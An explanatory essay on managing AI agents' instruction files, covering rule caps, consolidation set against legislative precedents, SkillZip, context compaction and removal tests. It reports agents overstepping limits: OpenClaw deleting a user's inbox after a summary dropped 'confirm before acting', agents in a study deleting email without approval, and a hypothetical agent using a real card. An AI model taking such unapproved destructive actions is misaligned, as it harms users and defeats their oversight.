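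OpenAI advises users to raise the limit or to split their instructions across nested folders. Moving text out of the main file and into these folders helps because an agent working on payments doesn't load the file for the warehouse. In Claude Code, a CLAUDE.md can also import other files, but Anthropic points out that the imported text loads along with it. If a 300-line file became a 100-line file with two 100-line imports, the model would still read all 300 lines.

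When the index is nearly full, Claude Code's reminder also includes an instruction to move detail into separate files. Moving detail is much easier than deciding which entries are stale. The number of separate files is not limited, so the agent's notes can keep growing while the index stays under 200 lines.

### An agent told to keep six rules

The limit on the number of rules can itself be only an instruction. In *When Rules Learn*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes rules for searching Chinese court cases, such as one that adds synonyms of each legal term to the search. At each of up to 500 steps, the agent could write a rule, test a combination of rules or delete a rule. Its prompts included an instruction to try to keep the number of rules within six.

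With Qwen3-4B, a small model, the agent ended with an average of 37.8 rules. With the larger gpt-oss-120b, it ended with 5.8, but it sometimes deleted a rule without testing it enough, even though the rule worked almost as well as the best ones it kept.

This is partly due to the prompts, which also told the agent to be "very cautious" about calling a rule ineffective, because a rule that does harm in one combination may help in another. That instruction can conflict with the limit, and Tao and colleagues observe that the small model focused on the caution and the large one on the limit. When there were more than six rules, the agent could also treat a rule as ineffective if it consistently helped less than some other rule. Read literally, that test could classify almost any rule except the best as ineffective, even one that improves the results when used alongside the best rule.

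The procedure for deleting a rule may have made things worse for the small model. The software asked the model seven times whether any rule should be deleted and, if at least four answers were yes, asked seven more times which one. It deleted a rule only if at least four of those answers named the same one. Among 38 rules, a dozen may be equally poor, and if the votes are split among them, no rule gets four. This safeguard against hasty deletion can therefore make it harder to delete any rule as the file grows.

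The surplus made good combinations harder to find. Six rules can form 63 combinations and 38 can form about 275 billion, far more than the agent could test. In the final test on held-back cases, the large model's searches found on average 61.6 percent of the relevant cases and the small model's found 60.3 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for three rules the researchers wrote. The models also differed in how well they planned their tests, so the difference between the two models doesn't measure the cap's effect. The final score also used the best combination from the whole run, so a good rule could still contribute after the agent had deleted it.

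### What a full skill store loses

Software can enforce a limit by deleting something whenever the store is full, but then the choice of what to delete matters more. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a store with room for 30 skills and had them solve 500 algebra problems, then 500 in geometry, then 500 in number theory. A model wrote new skills after failures. Once the store was full, the software removed the least used skills.

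As the agent moved from geometry to number theory, new specialised skills replaced older, more general ones in the store. The software deleted the older skills as they fell out of use.

Yu and colleagues compared this with a version that made room by merging related skills and protected skills that had often been useful. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the end of the sequence.

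| Model and method | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deletion | 84.3 | 58.9 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 nano, merging | 85.9 | 59.3 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, deletion | 82.6 | 50.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, merging | 84.4 | 51.1 | 76.1 |

Merging did better in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.6 points. With at most 1,000 test problems per subject, any one of these differences could be due to chance. The largest gains were in number theory, the newest subject, and the smallest were in geometry, which would be odd if merging helped mainly by preserving old skills. Perhaps it also produced better skills. Both versions had the same limit of 30, so the experiment shows a better way to manage a full store but not how much the limit itself reduced performance.

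A related test used short strategy notes instead of skills. After the agents moved on to new subjects, their average score on the old ones fell from 83.9 to 81.6 percent. When the software protected notes that the agents had repeatedly found reliable, the score fell only to 83.3 percent.

Deleting unused skills improved results for Tam and colleagues' agents, which attempted the same task repeatedly. In the mathematics experiment, however, the subject changed, and recent use did not reliably predict what the agent would need when an old subject came back. The bookshop's agent also moves between unrelated jobs, so it would have the same problem.

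### Three clear rules become one vague one

Suppose the bookshop sets a ceiling of sixty rules, which its file has already reached. A programmer corrects the agent, and the agent needs room for a new rule. It finds three that all seem to be about avoiding expensive mistakes:

- Rule 12: Never use a real customer's card in a payment test.
- Rule 27: Ask a programmer before deleting any customer record.
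- Rule 34: Show every price with tax included.

The agent replaces them with "Be careful with payments, customer data and prices." The file now holds 58 rules, which leaves room for the new one and one more. Some weeks later the agent tests the checkout with a real card. Because it carefully chose a small amount, it has arguably obeyed the replacement rule.

The agent could also have joined the three rules with commas and an "and", without changing what they require.

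| Version | Rules | Words | Definite requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate rules | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| The same rules in one sentence | 1 | 25 | 3 |
| "Be careful with payments, customer data and prices." | 1 | 8 | 0 |

Both replacements count the same under a ceiling on rules, although the joined sentence is no easier to follow than the original three. The vague version fits more easily under a ceiling on words. Counting requirements, as British Columbia did, would show that the joined sentence still contains all the original requirements, but the vague version would look like an improvement because it dropped some of them. The vague version does best on every measure of size, so a maintainer has to check separately that a merger keeps what the original rules required. Deleting rule 34 would have been better than merging all three, because the file's history would at least have shown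 the loss.

### When a cap helps

A cap prompts the maintainer to delete rules, which agents otherwise have no occasion to do. It works best if the maintainer can tell which rules are unnecessary. In Chakrabarti's work, compliance fell when maintainers pruned real files without recorded reasons, and a cap would make such maintainers prune more often.

The limit also has to cover every place the agent can store rules. If the bookshop limits only its main instruction file, the agent can move rules into skills, path-scoped files or its own notes. Some of these moves are worth making, as with rule 37, but none reduces the number of rules that somebody has to keep up to date and consistent. The shop could limit the tokens that load in an ordinary session and separately count all its rules, wherever they are stored.

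A programmer should be able to raise the limit when the agent's work expands. If the bookshop starts shipping to another country and the agent needs three more rules, a fixed limit would force it to delete three others, which may also be necessary. The programmer could instead raise the limit by three and record why. If the agent could raise the limit itself, it would probably do so whenever the file was full, since that is easier than choosing a rule to delete.

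## Rewriting many rules as fewer

The bookshop's agent shortened rules 12, 27 and 34 without checking that the new rule still required the same things. Consolidation has to pass that check. Let $A_R(s)$ be the set of actions that a rule set $R$ allows in situation $s$. Replacing $R$ with a shorter set $R'$ counts as consolidation only if

$$A_{R'}(s) = A_R(s) \quad \text{for every situation } s$$

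Other edits can also shorten a file. A *reform* changes the requirements on purpose, a *repeal* removes one, and a *summary* keeps the gist but loses some detail. The table applies each edit to rule 23 (do not upgrade the date library) and rule 31 (do not change any library's version without asking a programmer).

| Edit | New text | Change in what the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | "Ask a programmer before changing any library's version, and never upgrade the date library." | None |
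| Reform | "Ask a programmer before changing any library's version, and test delivery dates after upgrading the date library." | It may upgrade the date library with permission, if it then runs the tests |
| Repeal | Rule 31 alone | It may upgrade the date library with permission |
| Summary | "Be careful with library versions." | Unclear |

Consolidation removes only the bloat caused by repetition. It keeps the requirements the same, so it can't improve a bad rule or settle a contradiction. Rule 23 is too broad, so a faithful restatement of it is too broad as well. Rules 9 and 55 require different tools for installing packages, so any rewrite that lets the agent install packages has to drop one of those requirements.

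### How legislatures check a restatement

The British Parliament passes consolidation bills with little debate because they are understood to restate the law without changing it. Specialist government drafters write each bill, and a committee of both Houses examines it. Changes to the substance of the law normally go through a separate procedure, where members can debate them.

The drafters also publish a table of origins, which lists the old provisions behind each new clause, and a table of destinations, which shows where each old provision went. Readers can use them to find additions, which have no origin, and possible losses, which have no destination. Somebody still has to read the old and new texts side by side, because a clause can have an origin and still misstate it.

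### A missing "not"

In 1866 the US Congress authorised a commission to "revise, simplify, arrange, and consolidate" all federal statutes. According to the encyclopedia entry *Revised Statutes of the United States 18 Stat. 1 (1875)*, the commission was not supposed to change the substance of the law. The Revised Statutes, the country's first official code, were completed in 1874 and replaced the Acts they restated, so a copying mistake became law.

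In February 1875 the U.S. Congress passed an Act to correct errors and supply omissions. It amended more than sixty of the roughly 5,600 sections. These are some of the corrections:

| Section | Correction |
|---|---|
| 2504, on import duties | Inserts "not" before "exceeding" |
| 4601 | Changes "persecuting" to "prosecuting" |
| 3856 | Changes "crease" to "increase" |
| 1342, on military justice | Adds a ban on sentencing soldiers to be branded, marked or tattooed |
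| 2146, on crimes in Indian country | Adds an exception for crimes by one Indian against another |
| 2169, on naturalisation | Adds the words "being free white persons, and to aliens" |
| 2711 | Deletes a section about two ports that no longer existed |

Any careful reader would notice the errors "persecuting" and "crease". The missing exception in section 2146 is harder to notice because the sentence reads well without it, so a reader would have to compare it with the original Act to find the omission. The same is true of the ban on branding soldiers, which disappeared without leaving a gap in the text.

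The correction to section 2169 restored a racial restriction on who could become a citizen. Abolishing that restriction would have been a good reform, but dropping it by accident was still a failure of consolidation.

One round of corrections was not enough, so in February 1877 the U.S. Congress passed another Act "to perfect the revision", and a new edition followed in 1878. Its editor had no power to make corrections beyond those Congress had already made. He printed deleted and added words in brackets, with the deleted ones in italics, so readers could see what had changed.

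Congress was more cautious with the United States Code, which it first published in 1926. Unless Congress has enacted a title of the code as law in its own right, the original Acts prevail wherever the wording differs. An agent's maintainer could do the same by keeping the old rules and treating them as correct until someone has checked the rewritten ones.

### The Sentencing Code

Consolidation can be worth the risk when the old law is so scattered that people make mistakes applying it. By the 2010s, sentencing law in England and Wales was spread over dozens of Acts. Parliament had often replaced a provision for new offences but left the old version in force for earlier ones, so judges had to use the date of the offence to work out which version applied. When the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law, compiled the sentencing legislation in force in 2015, the result filled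 more than 1,300 pages.

The Commission also cited a count by the barrister Robert Banks, who examined 262 randomly chosen Court of Appeal cases from 2012. In 95 of them, or 36 percent, the original sentence was unlawful, meaning that the court had no power to pass it, not just that it was too harsh or too lenient. The figure is not an error rate for all sentences, since a case is more likely to reach the Court of Appeal if something has gone wrong. Still, the judges and lawyers in all 95 cases had a chance to notice the mistake at the time.

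Parliament dealt with the problem through two Acts in 2020. The Sentencing (Pre-consolidation Amendments) Act made the substantive changes. The main one, known as the "clean sweep", applied the current law to everyone convicted after the new sentencing code took effect, whatever the date of the offence, except that nobody could receive a heavier penalty than the law allowed when they committed the offence. The Sentencing Act then restated the amended law as a single code, which has applied to convictions since 1 December 2020.

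Much of the simplification came from the first step. Restating every historical layer faithfully would have made the rules tidier but not much easier to apply. The bookshop's programmers should likewise decide whether the shop uses npm or pnpm before the agent restates the rules about installing packages.

Parliament has since amended the code directly, for example in 2022, so new sentencing law is kept in one place. That doesn't prove that judges make fewer mistakes. Repeating Banks's count with people convicted since December 2020 would be a much better test.

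### Extracting the requirements first

*SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar discipline to skills. People wrote the original skills, and a program then revised them repeatedly in response to results on practice tasks. After five rounds, the skills were 5.6 times their original length for web search, 3.1 for mathematics and 6.7 for spreadsheets, an average the paper gives as about 5.2. Much of the added text was repetition, with the same rule appearing in several branches of a procedure and again in a warning or an example.

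SkillZip shortens such a skill in four steps:

1. A program splits the skill into numbered blocks, and a language model extracts a *typed contract* from them. This is a structured list of what the skill requires, sorted by kind: when to use the skill, which steps to take in what order, how to call each tool, which rules apply under which conditions, and what the output must look like. Every entry has to cite the blocks it came from.
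2. If the model is unsure what a passage requires, the passage stays in the skill word for word.
3. The software looks for entries that could share wording. It compares only compatible ones, so two calls to the same tool with different arguments can't merge.
4. It chooses the shortest version that still covers every extracted requirement, then writes it out using fixed templates.

If $K$ is the shared wording, $U$ is whatever remains separate and $L$ measures length in tokens, the fourth step minimises

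$$L(K) + L(U \mid K)$$

subject to the condition that $K$ and $U$ together cover the whole contract. Sharing has a cost, because the skill has to define the shared part and refer to it. Suppose a procedure of $q$ tokens appears $r$ times, a shared definition takes $d$ tokens and each reference takes $c$. Sharing pays if

$$d + rc < rq$$

A 40-token procedure that appears three times takes 120 tokens. Replacing the copies with a 45-token definition and three 6-token references reduces the total to 63. A 10-token procedure that appears twice is better left as it is, since a 14-token definition and two 6-token references would take 26 tokens instead of 20.

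A unique requirement survives even if it applies once a year, because the condition doesn't depend on how often a task needs it. Letting unused rules expire could lose such a requirement, as could shortening a skill and then trying it on sample tasks.

### What compression did to performance

The compressed skills were 31.2 percent shorter on average. Bai and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, and the average score was 0.577 with the compressed skills, 0.570 with the uncompressed skills, and 0.516 without any skill. Qwen3.7-Max did slightly worse with the compressed skill than with the uncompressed one on all three benchmarks, and Qwen3.6-Plus did better on all three. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the safest conclusion is that compression did no obvious harm.

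SkillReducer, an earlier method that does use sample tasks, shortened the same skills by only 9.2 percent, with an average score of 0.544. It was designed for skills padded with background material, which these skills mostly lacked.

A skill that grows to 5.2 times its original length and then shrinks by 31.2 percent is still about 3.6 times its original length. Some of the remaining text is presumably useful. The rest consists of needless requirements, which remain because consolidation has to keep every requirement.

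SkillZip can also consolidate the contract each time the agent proposes an addition. It keeps the contract in a separate file and compares the addition with related entries. If the addition repeats an existing requirement, SkillZip merges it into that requirement. Otherwise it refines an entry, adds a new one, or reorganises a few entries that can now share wording. From time to time it looks for ways to shorten the contract as a whole.

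In a 16-round test on mathematics, skills that were never consolidated grew to 2.5 to 3.7 times their original length, depending on the model. Skills consolidated from the first round grew to only 1.6 to 1.9 times, with no loss of accuracy. Starting consolidation at round eight was less effective. With Kimi K2.6, for example, the skill ended at 2.6 times its original length instead of 1.9.

### Four rules become one

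Suppose the bookshop's file contains these rules about its database:

- Rule 14: Back up the orders table before changing it.
- Rule 18: Back up the customers table before changing it.
- Rule 29: Back up the stock table before changing it.
- Rule 46: You may change the search table without a backup.

The agent could replace these rules with a general rule and an exception: "Back up every table before changing it, except the search table." That takes 11 words instead of 33. The agent can check whether the requirements are the same by comparing the old and new versions case by case.

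| Table | Old rules | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, customers, stock | Backup required | Backup required |
| Search | Backup optional | Backup optional |
| Newsletter, if the shop adds one | No rule | Backup required |

The merge is exact while the database has only four tables. When a fifth is added, the general rule requires a backup that the old rules didn't. The programmers may want that, but they should know that it is a reform. "Back up the orders, customers and stock tables before changing them" is also 11 words long and avoids the problem. It doesn't need the exception, because it leaves out the search table. With thirty tables, the general rule would be much shorter than a list, and the programmers would have a better reason to accept the change.

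The exception also needs care. If rule 46 had forbidden backups of the search table, perhaps because the table records what customers look for, "except" would be too weak. It would lift the duty to back up the table without banning backups. SkillZip's contract helps prevent this mistake by recording whether each rule is a duty, a ban or a preference.

### A merge that loses a condition

Two other rules look like an easy merge:

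- Rule 19: If an email fails, try once more.
- Rule 39: If a payment fails, try once more, but only after the bank confirms that it took no money.

The agent writes the rule "If an email or payment fails, try once more." A week later the connection to the bank drops just after the bank has taken a customer's money. The agent sees a failed payment, tries again and charges the customer twice.

*HYPERSKILL* (Xu, Yang and Huang, 2026) describes a memory system that merges a new skill into the most similar existing one if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Rules 19 and 39 would be likely candidates for merging, because most of their content matches and the condition is a small part of the text. The system did better than ten other memory systems on three benchmarks, but a success rate doesn't show which conditions the merges dropped.

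SkillZip stores the bank's confirmation as a condition attached to rule 39, so the merged text would have to keep it. This works only if the model extracts the condition. If the model records rule 39 as "retry failed payments once", the software checks the merged text against that entry and finds nothing missing. An optional audit extracts a second contract from the shortened skill and compares it with the first, but this can't reveal a condition missing from the first contract. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the extracted contract and does not prove that a model will behave the same way with both versions of the skill.

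An example in the SkillZip paper contains a mistake of this kind. SkillZip shortened a skill for competition mathematics from 936 tokens to 638, partly by removing repeated rules and partly by dropping small words. One original rule told the model to discard invalid candidates and not to list them in the final box, where the answer goes. The shortened version says "do not list final" about the box. Read literally, that forbids the box that another line requires. A capable model would probably guess the intended meaning.

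The shortened example also keeps the instruction to check each step of a long calculation without the original reason, "to prevent off-by-one or digit errors". SkillZip treats reasons as supporting material, which it may delete, so a maintainer who keeps reasons in a skill should save them elsewhere before compressing it.

### When a model rewrites its own rewriting

A simpler method is to ask a model to rewrite all its notes after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method for keeping an agent's notes. After 60 steps, the notes had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent achieved without any notes. The paper calls this *context collapse*. It resembles the wholesale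 rewrites in Chakrabarti's field data, but those followed a decision to start again, and this one did not.

This was a single case study with a model from 2025. The paper's remedy, ACE, keeps the notes as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. A model proposes small changes, and ordinary software merges them into the list, so no single step can erase everything.

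*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later found a slower kind of loss. It tested seven methods of keeping notes, including ACE, and each one lost performance after an early peak in at least one setting. In the clearest experiment, the researchers took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without notes, gave it the correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6 percent of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved every one.

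Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved exaggerates the decline, because some of those successes were luck. A larger test avoids this by running 33 puzzles ten times. In that test, the notes still lowered average accuracy considerably, from 58.5 percent without notes to 38.5 percent after ten rounds of updates.

Newer models had the same problem when they managed the notes themselves. Over 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40 to 58 percent, then fell to 48, which was still better than having no notes. GPT-5.5's score started at 78 percent, peaked at 80 and ended at 68.

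Zhang, Lin and colleagues also varied what GPT-5.4 could do at each update.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and reword lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the raw records | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewording the most damaging step. Forbidding it while still allowing deletion raised accuracy by 20.8 points. But accuracy rose by 20.0 points when a model that could only add lessons couldn't see the earlier ones, so building on old mistakes seems to do about as much harm. For a model that couldn't reword lessons, being able to delete them added 14 points. These results come from one model on one kind of puzzle, but they suggest that a maintainer who doubts a rule should delete it and write a new one instead of adjusting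 the wording again.

The decline occurred partly because the model dropped the conditions under which lessons applied, as the bookshop's agent did with rule 39. Mixing subjects made this worse. On a series of 15 science tasks, overgeneralised entries accumulated about five times as fast in a single set of lessons covering every task so far as in separate sets.

SkillZip also edits its text repeatedly, but it changes a few entries at a time and checks each change against a stored contract. For a maintainer without such software, the single-pass result suggests that the agent should consolidate from the original rules each time, not from its last restatement. The project's history already stores those originals. The maintainer can also record the origins of merged rules in a table, with notes such as "from rules 19 and 39", and put substantive changes in a separate commit.

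### An instruction lost in a summary

An agent also rewrites its instructions when it compacts a long conversation into a summary, but nobody checks whether the summary kept the requirements. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. She wrote in a post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, that she had told it to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the method had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

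Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she may have missed another instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and that she hadn't worked that part out. The incident is well documented, but this explanation of its cause is her own.

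Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could have this effect. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when a message such as "continue" prompted it to carry on, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

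The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional mail and spam.

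Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17 percent of such instructions on average. Most of the summarising models were small or open-weight, but larger models also lose instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

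The loss hardly affected the models' scores. For the two models with million-token windows, performance was about the same whether the software compacted early or late. The agent could reread its progress on the task from files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Steady scores, including SkillZip's benchmark results, are therefore poor evidence that prohibitions have survived.

Storing instructions outside the summary preserves them much better than asking for a better summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a separate program collect the user's constraints and append them after each compaction, which kept more than 90 percent of them. Claude Code users can get much of the same protection by putting lasting instructions in the project's main CLAUDE.md, which survives compaction.

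## Testing a rule by removing it

Consolidation keeps every requirement, including those nobody needs. To find those, a maintainer can use a *removal test*, which runs the same tasks with and without a rule and compares the results. If the agent succeeds in a share $p_1$ of its runs with the rule and $p_0$ without it, the rule contributes

$$\Delta = p_1 - p_0$$

A rule can sound sensible without changing what the agent does. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that tells the agent not to use "any", a label in the TypeScript programming language that turns off the checking of data types. The advice is good, but the model avoids the label even without it. Frequent use is also weak evidence that a rule helps, since an agent can read a rule in every session and do exactly what it would have done otherwise.

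### Chance, overlap and unread rules

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Suppose a rule raises the success rate from 70 to 80 percent. With three runs each way, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{3}} \approx 0.35$$

or 35 points, more than three times the real effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the maintainer would need about 290 runs each way.

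Running several different tasks is a better way to test whether a model needs a rule than repeating one task many times. Wang, Yao and colleagues wrote test tasks for 1,251 skills and measured how well models did without the skill. For a given skill, scores varied more between tasks than between runs of the same task. They estimate that running one task three times misjudges whether a model can do without a skill in 16.1 percent of cases. Running that task nine times lowers the error rate to 15.2 percent, while running three different tasks once each lowers it to 11.4 percent.

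Overlapping rules, such as the bookshop's rules 23 and 31, hide each other's effect. If delivery dates are correct in 95 percent of test runs with either rule or both, but in 40 percent with neither, removing one rule at a time makes each seem useless, though together they add 55 percentage points. The maintainer can avoid losing both by deleting each rule that seems useless before testing the next. The rule tested first is then the one removed, so it is better to start with the rule one would rather lose. Starting with rule 31 would remove it and keep the overly broad ban in rule 23.

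A test can also miss a rule's effect because the agent rarely or never reads the rule. If the agent opens a skill in one run out of ten, and its success rate is 60 percentage points higher when it does, the average difference over all runs is six points. If the agent never opens the skill, the expected difference is zero whatever the skill contains.

### Turning corrections into tests

Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, presents a three-command tool for Claude Code that applies removal tests to both new and old skills and rules.

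The developer runs `/harvest` at the end of a session. If something went from broken to working, the command saves a task that the agent can attempt later. The task consists of the broken version of the software, the developer's request word for word, the fix, and a check for whether an attempt succeeded. The check must fail on the broken version and pass on the fixed one. It must also pass without any tests the developer wrote as part of the fix, because an agent repeating the task would have no reason to write the same ones. The command also logs one line for each correction the developer made.

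`/evolve` looks for a problem that appears at least three times in that log or explains at least two failing tasks. One upgrade incident at the bookshop would not have been enough. When it finds such a problem, the model writes one new skill or rule, called a *candidate*. The agent then attempts the tasks in disposable copies of the project, alternating between the current instruction set and the same set with the candidate added. A cheap trial on the tasks behind the problem removes candidates that gain nothing. The main test uses every saved task, three times each way. A script, rather than the model, decides the result, and it keeps a candidate only if:

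- the agent passes at least two more runs overall, after subtracting any losses
- no task loses more than one of its three runs
- no task that the agent always passed before loses any
- the rule loaded, or the agent opened the skill, at least once

If the only objection is that a task got worse, Cortex tests that task again before rejecting the candidate.

`/prune` makes the same comparison for an existing item by removing it. It deletes the item only if the agent used it during the test and nothing measurable got worse without it.

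Whether Cortex is testing the addition or removal of an item, it counts only the tasks on which the item entered the agent's context. One candidate rule entered the context on 6 of 26 tasks. On the other 20, the agent read the same text with and without the candidate, so any difference was due to chance and Cortex ignored it. If the agent never uses an item during a removal test, Cortex keeps it and labels it "unmeasured". The bookshop's stock-counting skill, which the agent needs only in January, would therefore survive a test in July, whereas a program that deletes unused skills would remove it.

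### Results on new tasks

Giampieri tested Cortex on a small shop program built for the study, with four house rules that Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke. A script played the developer and gave a fixed reply to each kind of mistake. Cortex built an instruction set from scratch in each of four 26-session runs. The agent then attempted tasks that were new to Cortex.

| House rule | Success without Cortex's items | Success with them |
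|---|---|---|
| Record every change that users can see in the changelog | 0% | 97% |
| Calculate money with the project's own functions | 26% | 79% |
| Register, document and store a sample of each new export format | 2% | 52% |
| Read the time only through the project's own clock | 55% | 82% |
| None (ordinary bugs, for comparison) | 100% | 99% |

Across the four house rules, success rose by 55.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 34.1 to 74.1. Almost all the failures without Cortex's items were attempts that solved the task but broke the house rule. The rules were already in the project's contribution guide, but the agent opened that file in only 0.5 percent of those attempts.

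Giampieri also measured one unchanged instruction set twice. The second result was 3.3 points lower (interval −7.3 to 0.0). Changed conditions may explain part of the drop, since the second batch ran later. The study's main gain is far too large to be noise of that size, but some of its smaller differences are harder to trust.

In one run, a much simpler method achieved most of the benefit without any testing. Giampieri pasted the whole contribution guide into CLAUDE.md, which raised success on the house rules from 20.8 to 76.4 percent. Cortex's items reached 87.5 percent, a lead of 11.1 points with an interval from 0.0 to 22.5. However, the pasted guide took up room at every step, while each of Cortex's items loaded only for matching files.

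### Automatic loading did most of the work

Of the 18 items that Cortex kept, 16 were path-scoped rules, which load automatically. The other two were skills that appear in the agent's list only when it works on matching files. During testing, the agent opened such skills in 28 of the 66 attempts where they were listed. It never opened a skill that was always listed, in 198 attempts.

Giampieri also removed the file patterns from one run's items. The checklist for export formats, a skill, then appeared in every session, but the agent never opened it. Success on export-format tasks fell from 70 percent to zero, though the checklist's wording was the same. A maintainer who finds that a skill contributes nothing should therefore try changing how it loads before deleting it.

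File patterns can also be too narrow. In one of the four runs, Cortex limited its money rules to five named files. The rules loaded on the saved tasks and passed the test, but they did not load in any of the 30 attempts at new money tasks, where the success rate stayed at 27 percent. Testing on the saved tasks could not show that later work would involve other files.

### Useless and harmful instructions

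To check the method itself, Giampieri gave Cortex 29 candidates whose results were supposed to be known: 20 useless, five harmful and four good. Cortex kept none of the useless or harmful candidates, but this is weaker evidence than it seems.

The agent never opened the useless candidates, all skills, or the two harmful skills, so Cortex could not have kept them whatever they contained. The requirement that the agent open a skill was still worth having, because ten candidates seemed to help in the first trial although the agent had not opened them. In nine of those cases, the apparent gain came from a single lucky run.

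The three harmful candidates that were rules did load, but the first trial uses tasks that the agent has been failing, and harm shows only on tasks that it would otherwise pass. One trial included such a task, and the harmful rule made the agent fail it, but Cortex still reached no verdict because no task in that trial could have shown a gain. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Cortex can detect a harmful rule. Cortex also failed to keep two of the four good candidates, both skills that the agent never opened.

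Pruning gave the expected result for six of eight items. Cortex kept all four of its own items, and removing any of them lost at least nine runs. Of the four items Giampieri had planted, it deleted one useless skill and correctly skipped one that no task could reach. It kept another useless skill because two tasks went worse without it, even though the agent had not opened that skill in the test. It also left out a skill that the agent never opens, which it should have labeled "unmeasured".

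The useless skill that survived points to a bias in the pruning rule, which keeps an item if any task that the agent always passed loses a single run. Suppose a task really succeeds 90 percent of the time with or without the item. The chance that it passes all three runs with the item and loses at least one without it is

$$0.9^3 \times (1 - 0.9^3) \approx 0.20$$

With ten such tasks, this happens at least once in 89 percent of tests, and Cortex would keep a useless item each time. Cortex repeats the test before rejecting a new item for such a loss, but not before keeping an old one. This bias is safe for any one item, but over many items it lets useless ones accumulate.

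An agent may also still be able to read an item after its file is removed. Some of the copies used for testing still contained the item in the project's history. When Giampieri repeated the pruning test with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, the agent read the history and found item text in 72 of 300 attempts that were supposed to run without an item. There was no sign that this raised the success rate, but test copies should not include that history.

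### Review after each change of model

The instruction set that had raised Haiku 4.5's success by 66.7 points in one run raised Sonnet 5's by only 5.6, with an interval from −2.8 to 13.9. Sonnet 5 followed the house rules in 88.9 percent of attempts without help. When Cortex retested the four items, it found two it could remove. One was the money rule, which Sonnet 5 clearly didn't need, since it passed every new money task without it. The other was the checklist for export formats, which is a less certain case because the checklist still seemed to help by 11.1 points on new tasks, with an interval from −11.1 to 38.9.

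A rule that corrects a model's habit can become unnecessary when the model changes, even if the file and the work stay the same. Cortex therefore retests every item after a model change, but at other times tests only the few most in doubt.

A new model may also need rules that the old one did not. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared four open-weight models and found that 37 percent of skills were necessary for at least one model and unnecessary for at least one other. Overall model strength explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in scores without skills, whereas the specific pairing of model and skill explained 15 percent. The bookshop should keep its deleted rules and their test tasks, and try the rules again when it switches models. Reusing the tasks also makes each new review less work.

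Suppose the shop tests sixty rules on five tasks each, running each task three times with the rule and three times without it. That takes 1,800 attempts, which would cost about \$390 at the average price of a Sonnet 5 attempt in Giampieri's study. The tasks in that study were small, so real ones would probably cost more. Even so, three runs per task would detect only large effects.

### When no difference can mean two things

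If removing a rule makes no difference, the model may no longer need it, or the model may be failing both with and without it. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that a public library of skills should treat these cases differently, because a skill that leaves the model failing needs repair. They tested a published criterion that removes a skill when its measured effect is less than 10 points in either direction. It removed 57.5 percent of the skills that needed repair.

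One proposal is to remove a skill for a particular model only if that model scores at least 80 percent without it and another model does better with it. The second condition is meant to show that the task requires what the skill teaches. Nearly half of the high scores came from tasks on which the skill helped no other model.

For one project's instruction set, the objection matters less. A rule that has no effect is outside the minimum cover whether the agent succeeds or fails, so deleting it loses nothing if the test was fair. When Wang, Yao and colleagues deleted skills from a benchmark by either criterion, they detected no loss, while deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points. But the failure the rule was meant to prevent remains, so the maintainer should record it as unsolved and try better wording or a hook.

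### Failure rates, trial periods and tenure

Many systems judge skills from ordinary work, without running the same task with and without the skill. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about images and removes skills according to how often it calls them and what share of the calls fail. This method needs no extra runs, but it can make a useful skill look bad because its tasks are hard. If a repair guide raises the agent's success on the bookshop's hardest faults from 10 to 30 percent, the guide still has a 70 percent failure rate. A useless note that the agent reads before correcting spelling may have a failure rate of nearly zero.

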